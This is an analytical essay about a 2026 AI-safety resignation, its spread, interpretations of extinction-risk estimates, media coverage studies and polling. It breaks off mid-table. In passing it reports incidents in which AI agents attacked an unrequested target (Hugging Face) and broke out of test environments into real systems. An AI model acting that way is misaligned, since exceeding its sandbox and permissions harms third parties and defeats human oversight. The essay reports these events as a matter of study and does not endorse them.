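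Coxon's most repeated claim was that the people developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. He also wrote that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. In his view, many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes. People at Anthropic had, but they were trying to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He urged researchers to consider calling for different conditions, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. NDTV printed most of the text, which contains no new evidence about any AI system. Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believed, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026).

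The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes before the first post, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026). *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Reporter.gr's Greek summary of the interview, gives more of his reasoning. Colleagues had begun to use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame", and he thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

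### The replies

People had resigned over AI safety before, but this time senior people who still worked at the company publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He thought the risk from present models was low, and was worried instead about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems began improving themselves.

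Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". On 9 September Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment.

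Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded at length on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

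His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, a step Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting, and he still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them.

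The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible player and "wasn't calling out to us", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* That is a generous reading, because Coxon had just written that neither company was acting responsibly. It has some basis, since Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Still, viewers who heard about the resignation only from Amodei would not have known that Coxon had accused Anthropic too.

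They also disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban and objected to a private company launching the "endgame" on its own authority. paddo argues that Amodei accepted the diagnosis but restated the case for carrying on. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial pressure makes the danger worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Sam Altman of OpenAI nevertheless promised evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

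Other politicians had reacted within about 48 hours of the posts. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Bernie Sanders called senators to a briefing on the dangers of AI and was working on a bill to pause its development. He had been drafting the bill before Coxon resigned, so his response is better explained by concerns he already held than by Coxon persuading him.

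### How far the posts travelled

The first post got nearly 76 million views overnight, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, which credits the trade publication Deadline. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported over 115 million on 9 September, Forlini (2026) more than 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September, and Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* 164.8 million later that week. By the morning of 13 September the post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts. Nearly nine-tenths of those views came in the first two days.

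X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can account for several views, and many users will have scrolled past without reading. Huamani (2026) nevertheless wrote that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, in the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, and Lichtenberg wrote of over 100 million accounts. The true audience must have been smaller, though it was certainly huge for the subject.

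When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his post drew 6.1 million views, about one twenty-eighth of Coxon's total. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, and his letter drew roughly 1 million views in 48 hours. The three men gave different warnings, although Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's and paddo thinks all three warnings were the same. The line people remember from Leike is his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma wrote, in a letter with footnotes, that the world was in peril from several crises besides AI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* made fun of the letter and of his plan to study poetry. Coxon named two companies, said that AI could kill everyone and gave a date. His post may have spread further partly because a stranger could understand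 it in one reading.

### Four explanations

paddo credits the replies. Earlier resignations had met with silence from colleagues, whereas Hubinger and the others turned one man's claim into something closer to a disclosure. This is plausible, because a statement from someone who still depends on the company for a salary is a strong elite cue. The difficulty is the order of events. Senior people are more likely to answer a post that is already everywhere, so their replies could have been partly a result of its success. At least one item on paddo's list also seems to be out of sequence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did write that the time called for "extreme caution", but the sentence appears to come from a blog post he published two days before Coxon resigned.

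Coxon gave Wired a different explanation for why his warning had spread when so many similar ones had not. He called it "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Leike and Sharma had no such example to point to. The summer's incidents did little physical harm, but they had what the social amplification framework calls high signal value.

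Lichtenberg emphasises anger over data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Three organisations tracking American opinion on them found that it shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In later surveys, at least 71% opposed a local data centre, more than opposed a nuclear plant, and in one survey 77% worried about electricity rates. Local resistance blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. People angry about their electricity bills may be readier to believe the worst of AI companies, though the bills give them no particular reason to believe that AI could cause human extinction. Sharma resigned just as opinion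 was turning, whereas Leike had resigned well before.

The last possible explanation is an availability cascade, in which people took the warning seriously because everyone else seemed to. If so, what started it could have been almost arbitrary. Lichtenberg notes that a post can become visible enough to grow on its own popularity because of the platform's software or who happened to share it first. This would help explain how an account with hardly any followers got more attention than far better-known people. Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a slightly different explanation, a "preference cascade", in which people reveal what they already believed once it feels safe. The replies from Anthropic's staff look like that. An availability cascade better describes members of the public who had never thought about extinction before that week, because they had no hidden belief to reveal.

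The July letter suggests that the incidents, the anger and the support of colleagues were not enough on their own to produce the political response that followed the resignation. The letter came after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and after opinion on data centres had turned, and in it more than a thousand AI employees corroborated one another. Yet according to Lichtenberg, neither the letter nor three other earlier episodes drew a comparable political response. The letter had neither one individual's story nor a plain statement that everyone might die. Alarm may also have needed more time to build, since METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation of the break-in only in late August.

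Better evidence could narrow down the explanations. X could check whether hourly views grew faster after Hubinger's reply. Surveys could show whether people who knew about the Hugging Face incident were more worried by Coxon than similar people who did not. If data centres mattered most, the post should have spread faster near proposed sites and drawn less attention in countries without disputes over them. News outlets in India, Greece and South Africa covered the story, which suggests that American electricity bills were not essential. To test for a cascade, researchers could post the same warning in several separate online communities. If it spread widely in some but not in others, chance and imitation would explain much of its spread.

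None of this would settle why the post spread in September, because the possible causes all occurred at once. Hourly counts could show that views jumped after Hubinger replied, but not how far the post would have spread without him. The causes may also have depended on one another. For example, colleagues' support may have mattered only because the public was already uneasy. Leike, Sharma and Coxon differed in wording, timing, employer and allies, and three cases are far too few to separate the effects of those differences.

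### What 10% means inside a laboratory and outside it

Hubinger's estimate alarmed people partly because he was in charge of the problem. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares it to Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that the company does not know how to make it safe. The article also explains that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

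Aviation authorities have records of millions of flights, so they can estimate the probability of a crash from how often crashes have happened. No such record exists for superintelligence, so a researcher who says 10% is reporting a degree of belief. Two people can reach the same figure for different reasons. One might have worked through several ways in which control could fail, while another might feel that nobody understands the question well enough to justify a much lower figure.

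An outsider who takes 10% for a measurement has therefore misunderstood it, but may still be right to find it intolerable. If engineers knew so little about an aircraft that they could not put the risk of a crash below one in ten, passengers would have as much reason to stay off as if one in ten had already crashed. Deep uncertainty is a reason to distrust the exact figure, but not a reason to feel reassured, because the real danger could be higher as well as lower. The comparison with aircraft is weaker in other ways. Hubinger was not talking about the models that people already use, and nobody can opt out of the risk from a superintelligence as a passenger can refuse to fly. Tom's Guide reports that many readers could not imagine a chatbot killing anyone, and that the writer's mother texted to ask why the researcher would say such a thing.

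Some critics think the figures have no proper meaning even inside the laboratories. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* attributes them to a strange niche community whose members assign probabilities to things they have no framework for estimating. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but finds his account of the laboratories disturbing and plausible. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The exposure is clear enough, since it is every human life, but the hazard is only "AI", which could mean almost anything. He also wonders what Marks could have meant by outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction.

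Benthall is right that a vague event makes for a poor forecast, but vagueness does not make the event less likely. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues more usefully that forecasters can analyze an event without past cases, but should define the outcome, state their assumptions and say what would change their minds. Hubinger did some of this in his short reply. He named human extinction as the event, gave a period and identified self-improving AI as the route, but did not explain why his answer was more than 10% rather than 1% or 50%.

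Amodei told CNN that "a 10% chance" sounds like "a roll of the dice", and that it is more illuminating to think of forking paths. On the right path the chance of disaster is very low, and on the wrong one it could be higher than 10%. Both descriptions can be true. For example, if the two paths are equally likely, with a 1% chance of catastrophe on one and 19% on the other, the overall chance is 10%. Amodei's version is more helpful than a single number to governments and companies, which can influence the path, but less helpful to a member of the public who has no say and still faces a 10% chance. It also sounds more hopeful, which suits an executive who intends to keep building. Amodei had himself used a single number a year earlier, when he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

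### Errors in the retelling

Some retellings changed or dropped the time limits on the risk estimates, although a 10% chance within a decade is considerably more alarming than a 10% chance at any time. Coxon referred to the end of the decade, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. A summary of the episode by paddo merged the two, saying that Hubinger put the chance of extinction at over 10% "this decade". Nolan described Hubinger's figure as close to the 10% found for one question in a 2022 survey of AI researchers, but the survey had set no ten-year limit.

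Other outlets changed who was reported to believe what. Coxon had reported that AI developers believed AI *could* kill everyone. *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade*, a comment piece in the South African newspaper The Citizen, turned this into a belief among researchers that a massive tragedy was "only a matter of time". The headline of IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* attributed Coxon's deadline to Amodei, although the article explains that Amodei declined to reduce the risk to one number.

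At least one error made the story less frightening. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the Hugging Face incident as an agent misbehaving in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, when Hugging Face was the victim. A reader would have pictured a collaboration that went slightly wrong, not the attack on another company that was one of Amodei's two reasons for concern.

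### The allegation of a publicity operation

The day after the posts, Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, wrote that they looked like the start of a sophisticated and well-funded public relations operation to help Democrats regulate AI. Townhall (2026), a conservative website, collected the evidence for this. Coxon had given a newspaper an exclusive before posting from an account that had attracted almost no attention. Within 15 minutes, Nathan Calvin, Peter Wildeford and Daniel Kokotajlo, all from organisations that campaign or publish on AI risk, had reposted him. The 14th person to repost him worked for Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's philanthropic organisations.

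The Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and Coxon replied, "Not at all." He had clearly arranged the timing with The Wall Street Journal, so his denial makes sense only if "third parties" meant campaigners or funders, which is probably how he understood the question. paddo regards the arrangement as an ordinary press embargo that anyone leaving with a message might use.

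The early reposts are harder to interpret. It is a little surprising that busy advocates found an obscure account so quickly, and Coxon or a mutual friend may have told them to look out for it. But the newspaper story had already been online for 18 minutes, and people who work on AI risk would be among the first to read it and search for its subject. Both explanations fit the timestamps. Messages sent before 8 September could show whether the advocates were told in advance, but Townhall cites none.

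The scholarship shows only that Coxon had a connection with the movement four years before he resigned. That is relevant to how he came to his opinions, but it is not evidence that a funder told him to resign or wrote his posts. Moskovitz was also an investor in Anthropic, which Coxon had just accused of gambling with people's lives. Townhall itself concedes that none of this necessarily disproves what Coxon said, and also raises the rival suspicion that such fear is good marketing for AI companies.

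Critics also attacked his credentials. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his equity there vested. The journalist Jordan Schachtel argued from a conference photograph taken on 8 July that Coxon had worked there for less than two months. If Schachtel is right, Coxon misstated his tenure, which would fairly count against him as a witness, but he would still have left without the shares. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest in the industry. NDTV misled its readers by calling his time at Anthropic a three-year stint, since it lasted four months at most on either account.

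Alberto considers it irrelevant whether anyone orchestrated the campaign. That is correct about the danger itself and what Hubinger believes about it, but orchestration would matter somewhat to what the view count means, because a hidden campaign would have made organised support look like spontaneous interest. Still, a handful of early reposts could at most have helped the post start spreading. They cannot account for most of the 169 million views, or for why Anthropic's own staff agreed.

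## What news reports and fiction show people

Coxon's posts reached a huge audience in two days, but people also come across the subject every day in news, short videos and films. Simon found in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (2026) that AI appeared in about 10% of the stories that more than 1,600 English-language outlets published between January 2025 and June 2026, while climate change appeared in about 2%.

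That 10% includes stories that mention AI only in passing. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) searched 12 news organisations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and retrieved 48,201 articles, some about the airline Air India. Only 8,924 had AI as a central topic. Simon's figure therefore measures how often readers come across the term, and the share of stories with AI as a central topic is probably much smaller.

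### How researchers turn news into numbers

In a content analysis, researchers choose a sample of news, video or other material, define categories, and have coders (people or software) sort the sample into them. Each step affects the result. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) covered 498 articles about AI in Danish companies, of which coders rated 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. Articles about fraud or schools might well have been more negative, so the 47% describes business news, not Danish coverage of AI in general.

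Researchers usually check the coding by having two coders label the same items independently. Raw agreement is misleading because coders who guess will agree some of the time, so a score called Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Suppose two coders each call half of 100 headlines alarming. If they were guessing, they would agree on about 50. If they agree on 75, they have reached 25 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, so kappa is 0.5. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0.

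Many recent studies use a language model to code articles, because reading tens of thousands of them by hand takes too long. A model can be reliable on one question and nearly useless on another. Komsany (2026) compared GPT-4 with human coders on Arabic TikTok videos about preventing cancer. The model and the human coders agreed perfectly on which cancer each video concerned, but agreed little on the video's tone (kappa = 0.15), because the model worked from text, which didn't convey the speakers' emotional delivery.

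### Which harms the news reported

For their July 2025 study, Allaham and colleagues searched a global news database for 40 terms, such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition", in English-language articles from outlets in six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. After they filtered out sites such as press-release services, 178,172 links remained, but they could retrieve the text of only 31,252 articles. The other pages had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up forms.

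The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described some effect of AI and summarise each negative effect in a sentence. This produced 36,793 negative impacts from 12,385 articles. The model then put each impact into one of seven risk categories. Tested against 300 impacts that the researchers had labelled by hand, it had an F1 score, which falls with missed items and false alarms, of 0.90 out of a possible 1.

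The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that reported each kind of risk. It covers only articles that reported at least one negative impact, and the columns add up to more than 100% because an article could report more than one kind of risk.

| Risk category | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
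| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| *Number of articles* | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

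Socioeconomic harms, such as lost jobs and growing inequality, came first in the United States and South Africa, while malicious use, such as scams and disinformation, came first in the other four countries. But the South African and Israeli columns mostly describe one news site each, because The Daily Maverick supplied 148 of the 206 South African articles and The Jerusalem Post supplied 190 of the 266 Israeli ones.

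In the American results, a single category can also cover very different stories. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 25% of those from left-leaning ones, but the outlets reported different kinds of bias, so their readers could come away with nearly opposite ideas of what biased AI means. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that chatbots were skewed against conservatives. The left-leaning coverage included mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software flagged her as a carjacking suspect.

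Centre-right outlets, which include Forbes and Fox Business, reported socioeconomic risks in 40% of their articles, more than left-leaning outlets did, so the differences don't follow a simple left-to-right pattern. The right-leaning group was much smaller, with about 6% of the American articles, most of them from a few sites such as HotAir, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller.

### How much of the coverage concerned extinction

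The July study doesn't resolve this question because it has no separate category for existential risk. Its category for safety, failures and limitations includes AIs that pursue their own goals against human interests, but also unreliable chatbots, decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. The American figure of 20% is therefore not the share of articles about an AI takeover. Other parts of the argument for existential risk fall elsewhere: weapons that cause mass harm are under malicious use, a reckless race between companies is under the socioeconomic category, and people's gradual loss of control over decisions is under human-computer interaction.

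*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a paper by the same researchers from six months earlier, covered the same period in 27 countries but used different categories, including a separate one for existential risk. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported a negative impact. Societal risks, such as job losses and deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as breaches of privacy, in 32.9%. Environmental risks appeared in only 1.9%, which reflects the age of the sample, as it ends well before the American dispute over data centres.

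Existential risk looks even rarer among all 42,853 articles the researchers retrieved. It appeared in fewer than 3% of them, because the model found no negative impact in most.

The 7% is approximate. In a hand-labelled test, GPT-4o found 95% of the impacts that people had classed as existential, but a quarter of the impacts it put in that category belonged elsewhere. If its error rates were the same throughout, the true figure would be nearer 6%. The instructions printed in the paper also define existential threats as unequal access to AI, a definition apparently copied from another category. The test result suggests that this had little effect, perhaps because the model relied on the category's name or because the mistake is only in the printed version.

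Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles against 6.8%. These figures give equal weight to every article that mentions the risk, regardless of how much it says about the subject or how many people read it. An article about office jobs that quotes one warning about extinction counts as much as an article devoted to the subject.

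### Whether the tone was alarming

Earlier research found that news coverage of AI was often optimistic. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) summarises a 2017 study in which Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times. They found growing concern about losing control of AI, but also hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was positive about AI and treated it as an economic story.

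Many people read only the headlines. In 2023 Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins examined British headlines about ChatGPT and AI and found no evidence of strong political polarisation, according to Allaham and colleagues. A 2018 study of British coverage had found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Opinion may have changed between the two studies, but headlines also have little room to show such differences. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint, found that nearly two-thirds of coverage was neutral and that strongly framed headlines tended to present AI as an opportunity.

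ChatGPT's arrival brought more talk of catastrophe. In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, and often found comparisons with nuclear weapons. They criticised journalists for treating AI's arrival as inevitable and giving too little space to people who wanted to resist it, though they did not think the papers had simply hyped AI. Treating AI as inevitable is a problem in cheerful articles as well as frightening ones, since both can leave readers thinking that nobody has a choice.

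More recent studies seem to disagree about tone. Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* reports that the media analysis firm Carma rated 57% of AI coverage optimistic. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, found that their coverage was cautious in tone and focused more on everyday uses than speculative futures. But a cautious journalist who doubts that a chatbot can do what its maker promises may make readers less worried about superintelligence as well as less excited.

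The same study found that articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Who gets quoted therefore matters, and a few people get most of the attention. In 2025, Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Elon Musk 27%, according to Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026). Dario Amodei, whose warnings dominated the news in September 2026, received 4%.

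Piper and Pearman used two language models to infer the moral of each article in a sample of news from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published from January 2022 to September 2024. The morals of North American articles were more often about risk, greed and scepticism, and less often about progress and cooperation. Using a statistical model, they estimated a 33% chance that a North American article about AI was negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. The chance was 41% for North American articles on other subjects, which suggests that the continent's journalists were negative in general and somewhat less so about AI.

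When Piper and Pearman adjusted for negative tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions fell from 15 percentage points to 5. This drop is weaker evidence than the comparison with other subjects. An article about a real danger from AI is negative because of the danger, so adjusting for tone may remove some of the concern about AI that they wanted to measure. The two language models also agreed only modestly on which morals were most common.

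### Why rising incident counts are hard to read

News reports are also used to count AI incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of harms and near-harms reported in the media. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that such a count depends on how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use AI, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. A rising count can therefore look like evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous when it isn't. For example, if use tripled while the danger of each use halved, the number of incidents would rise by 50%. The count could also fall because journalists had lost interest.

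OECD researchers (2026) reported in a presentation that the number of AI incidents was rising but remained stable relative to all the AI-related events their system detected. More news about AI could therefore account for much of the increase. AI may still have become more harmful, because the researchers compared incidents with other news rather than with how much AI is used.

### What people see on TikTok and YouTube

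Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, a newsletter article, examines about 25,000 videos about AI from 2026, with more than 2 billion views in total. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that opposed it by about three to one. Memes and visual effects, such as dancing pandas, were the largest group of favourable videos and drew 43% of their views. Videos about careers and productivity, including one in which ChatGPT helped somebody plan a way out of debt, drew another 25%.

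Videos about the theft of artists' work received the largest share of hostile-video views, at 22%, followed by those about deepfakes and misinformation, at 19%. Job losses accounted for 13%, existential risk for 8% and data centres for 6%. If hostile videos received about a quarter of all views, those about existential risk received roughly 2% of the total.

The three-to-one ratio is less reliable than the ranking of subjects. Free Systems found the videos by searching for words associated with positive or negative feelings, so a different list of words could have produced a different ratio. Language models then sorted the videos, and they could have counted a silly video made with AI as embracing the technology even if its maker had no opinion about it. View counts also can't be used to tell whether viewers laughed, agreed or were disgusted. Researchers at UC Davis are analysing more than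 50,000 YouTube videos and their viewers' comments, which should give a better idea of how audiences react.

Many of the most popular videos about existential risk were clips of Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known figures, or summaries of their views. On this subject, social media partly carried the same elite cues as newspapers. Other videos changed the warning's meaning, including one that called AI "very demonic".

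### Robot revolts and missing stories

Fiction showed people dangerous AI long before there was news about it, and robot revolt has been a familiar plot since *R.U.R.* in 1920. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal were among the researchers behind the Royal Society's 2018 report, *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter*. They argue that people develop intelligent machines against a background of stories about them, and that these stories often fit the current technology badly (described in Chubb, Reed and Cowling, *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, 2022).

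Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about which stories about AI dominate and which are missing. The scholars said that hopeful stories are either too optimistic about AI solving the world's problems or treat it as a sort of magic. In the frightening stories, AI either takes over the world or threatens a person's livelihood and safety. The scholars found stories missing about ordinary uses, such as gardening, cleaning, caring for elderly people and tracking bird migration. They blamed the media, science fiction writers and technology companies, which all compete for attention.

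Chubb and colleagues say that they studied what experts believe about the stories rather than the stories themselves. Some of the gaps have also closed since 2020. Videos about using AI for job applications, personal budgets and learning the guitar are now common on TikTok and YouTube, because millions of people have everyday experiences with ChatGPT and similar tools to talk about.

The interviewees also thought that the dominant stories mislead the public about what AI can do. This is plausible, and the journalists who compared Cambridge's research centre to the Terminator films certainly took their picture of the danger from fiction. But the interviews did not measure what audiences believe. A survey that found more fear among fans of robot films would not settle the question either, because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to watch them. Researchers would need to randomly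 assign people to watch either a robot film or an unrelated one, and ask them about AI before the film and again some weeks later.

Studies of how films affect viewers should ask what viewers think the danger is, as well as how afraid they are. A film might leave someone no more frightened but convinced that the threat is a metal soldier that hates people. That person could then dismiss a serious warning because no such machine exists. One TikTok video in the Free Systems sample warned that people could misuse a new Anthropic model if it got "into the wrong hands", but illustrated this with Ultron, a film robot that acts on its own to try to exterminate humanity.

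## What polls find, and how the question shapes the answer

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, less than a week after Coxon resigned. Nearly two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it.

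In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

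In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, and 33% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

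Polls taken within about a month of each other found that 33%, 63% and 73% of Americans seemed to fear for humanity's survival. Opinion can hardly have changed that much so quickly, so most of the gap must come from differences in the questions.

### One result, several headlines

Politico's poll offered five levels of risk. Of the respondents, 17% said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate risk, 15% a very small risk and 7% no risk. The other 15% could not answer, according to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*.

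Writers can summarize the same poll answers in several ways, all arithmetically correct. A writer who counts only the top two answers can report that 37% of Americans see a serious danger. Adding the people who chose "moderate" gives 63%, and including everyone who saw any risk gives 78%. A writer who wants to calm readers can say that 48% think the risk is moderate at most. Leaving out the people who could not answer raises the 63% to 74%.

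Politico chose 63%, and most other outlets followed. That figure depends heavily on the word "moderate", and nobody knows what probability people had in mind when they picked it. The next option down was "very small", so someone who put the chance at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, could reasonably have chosen either.

The 37% is less exposed to this problem, and other polls give it some support. It is close to the 33% who saw a high risk in October. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Three pollsters asking different questions thus put the share of people who think the danger is large at between 27% and 37%.

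Headline writers changed the verbs as well as the numbers. Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, but its article quotes Politico's statement that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day". A person can call a risk moderate without fearing it. The headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went further. In the spring, YouGov's *AI* (2026) let people choose as many feelings about AI as they liked, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and only 23% "scared". The warnings in September may have frightened more people, but Politico's risk question did not measure how frightened people were.

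Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report, said that a third of respondents chose "moderate", when 26% did. It also said that 70% of Kamala Harris's voters had called the risk moderate, when 70% had called it moderate *or higher*, which made them sound calmer than they were. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) concluded that people "are growing leery of AI", but a single poll cannot show a trend. CBS News misstated its own poll in a video titled *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*, while its article reported that most Americans *worry* about AI models harming people.

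### When people can decline to take a side

Ipsos carried out two of the autumn polls less than a month apart and got very different results. In the September poll for Reuters, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% said it was having a positive one. In the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good.

The polls probably differ mainly in how easily people could avoid taking a side. Half of the Reuters respondents were unsure or did not answer, while almost everyone in the October poll took a side. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) offered a middle option, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose it. The table shows the same pattern across five polls, in percentages.

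| Poll | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Neither, equal or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | AI's value to society | 57 | 42 | 1 |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Harm or good in daily life | 53 | 34 | 13 |
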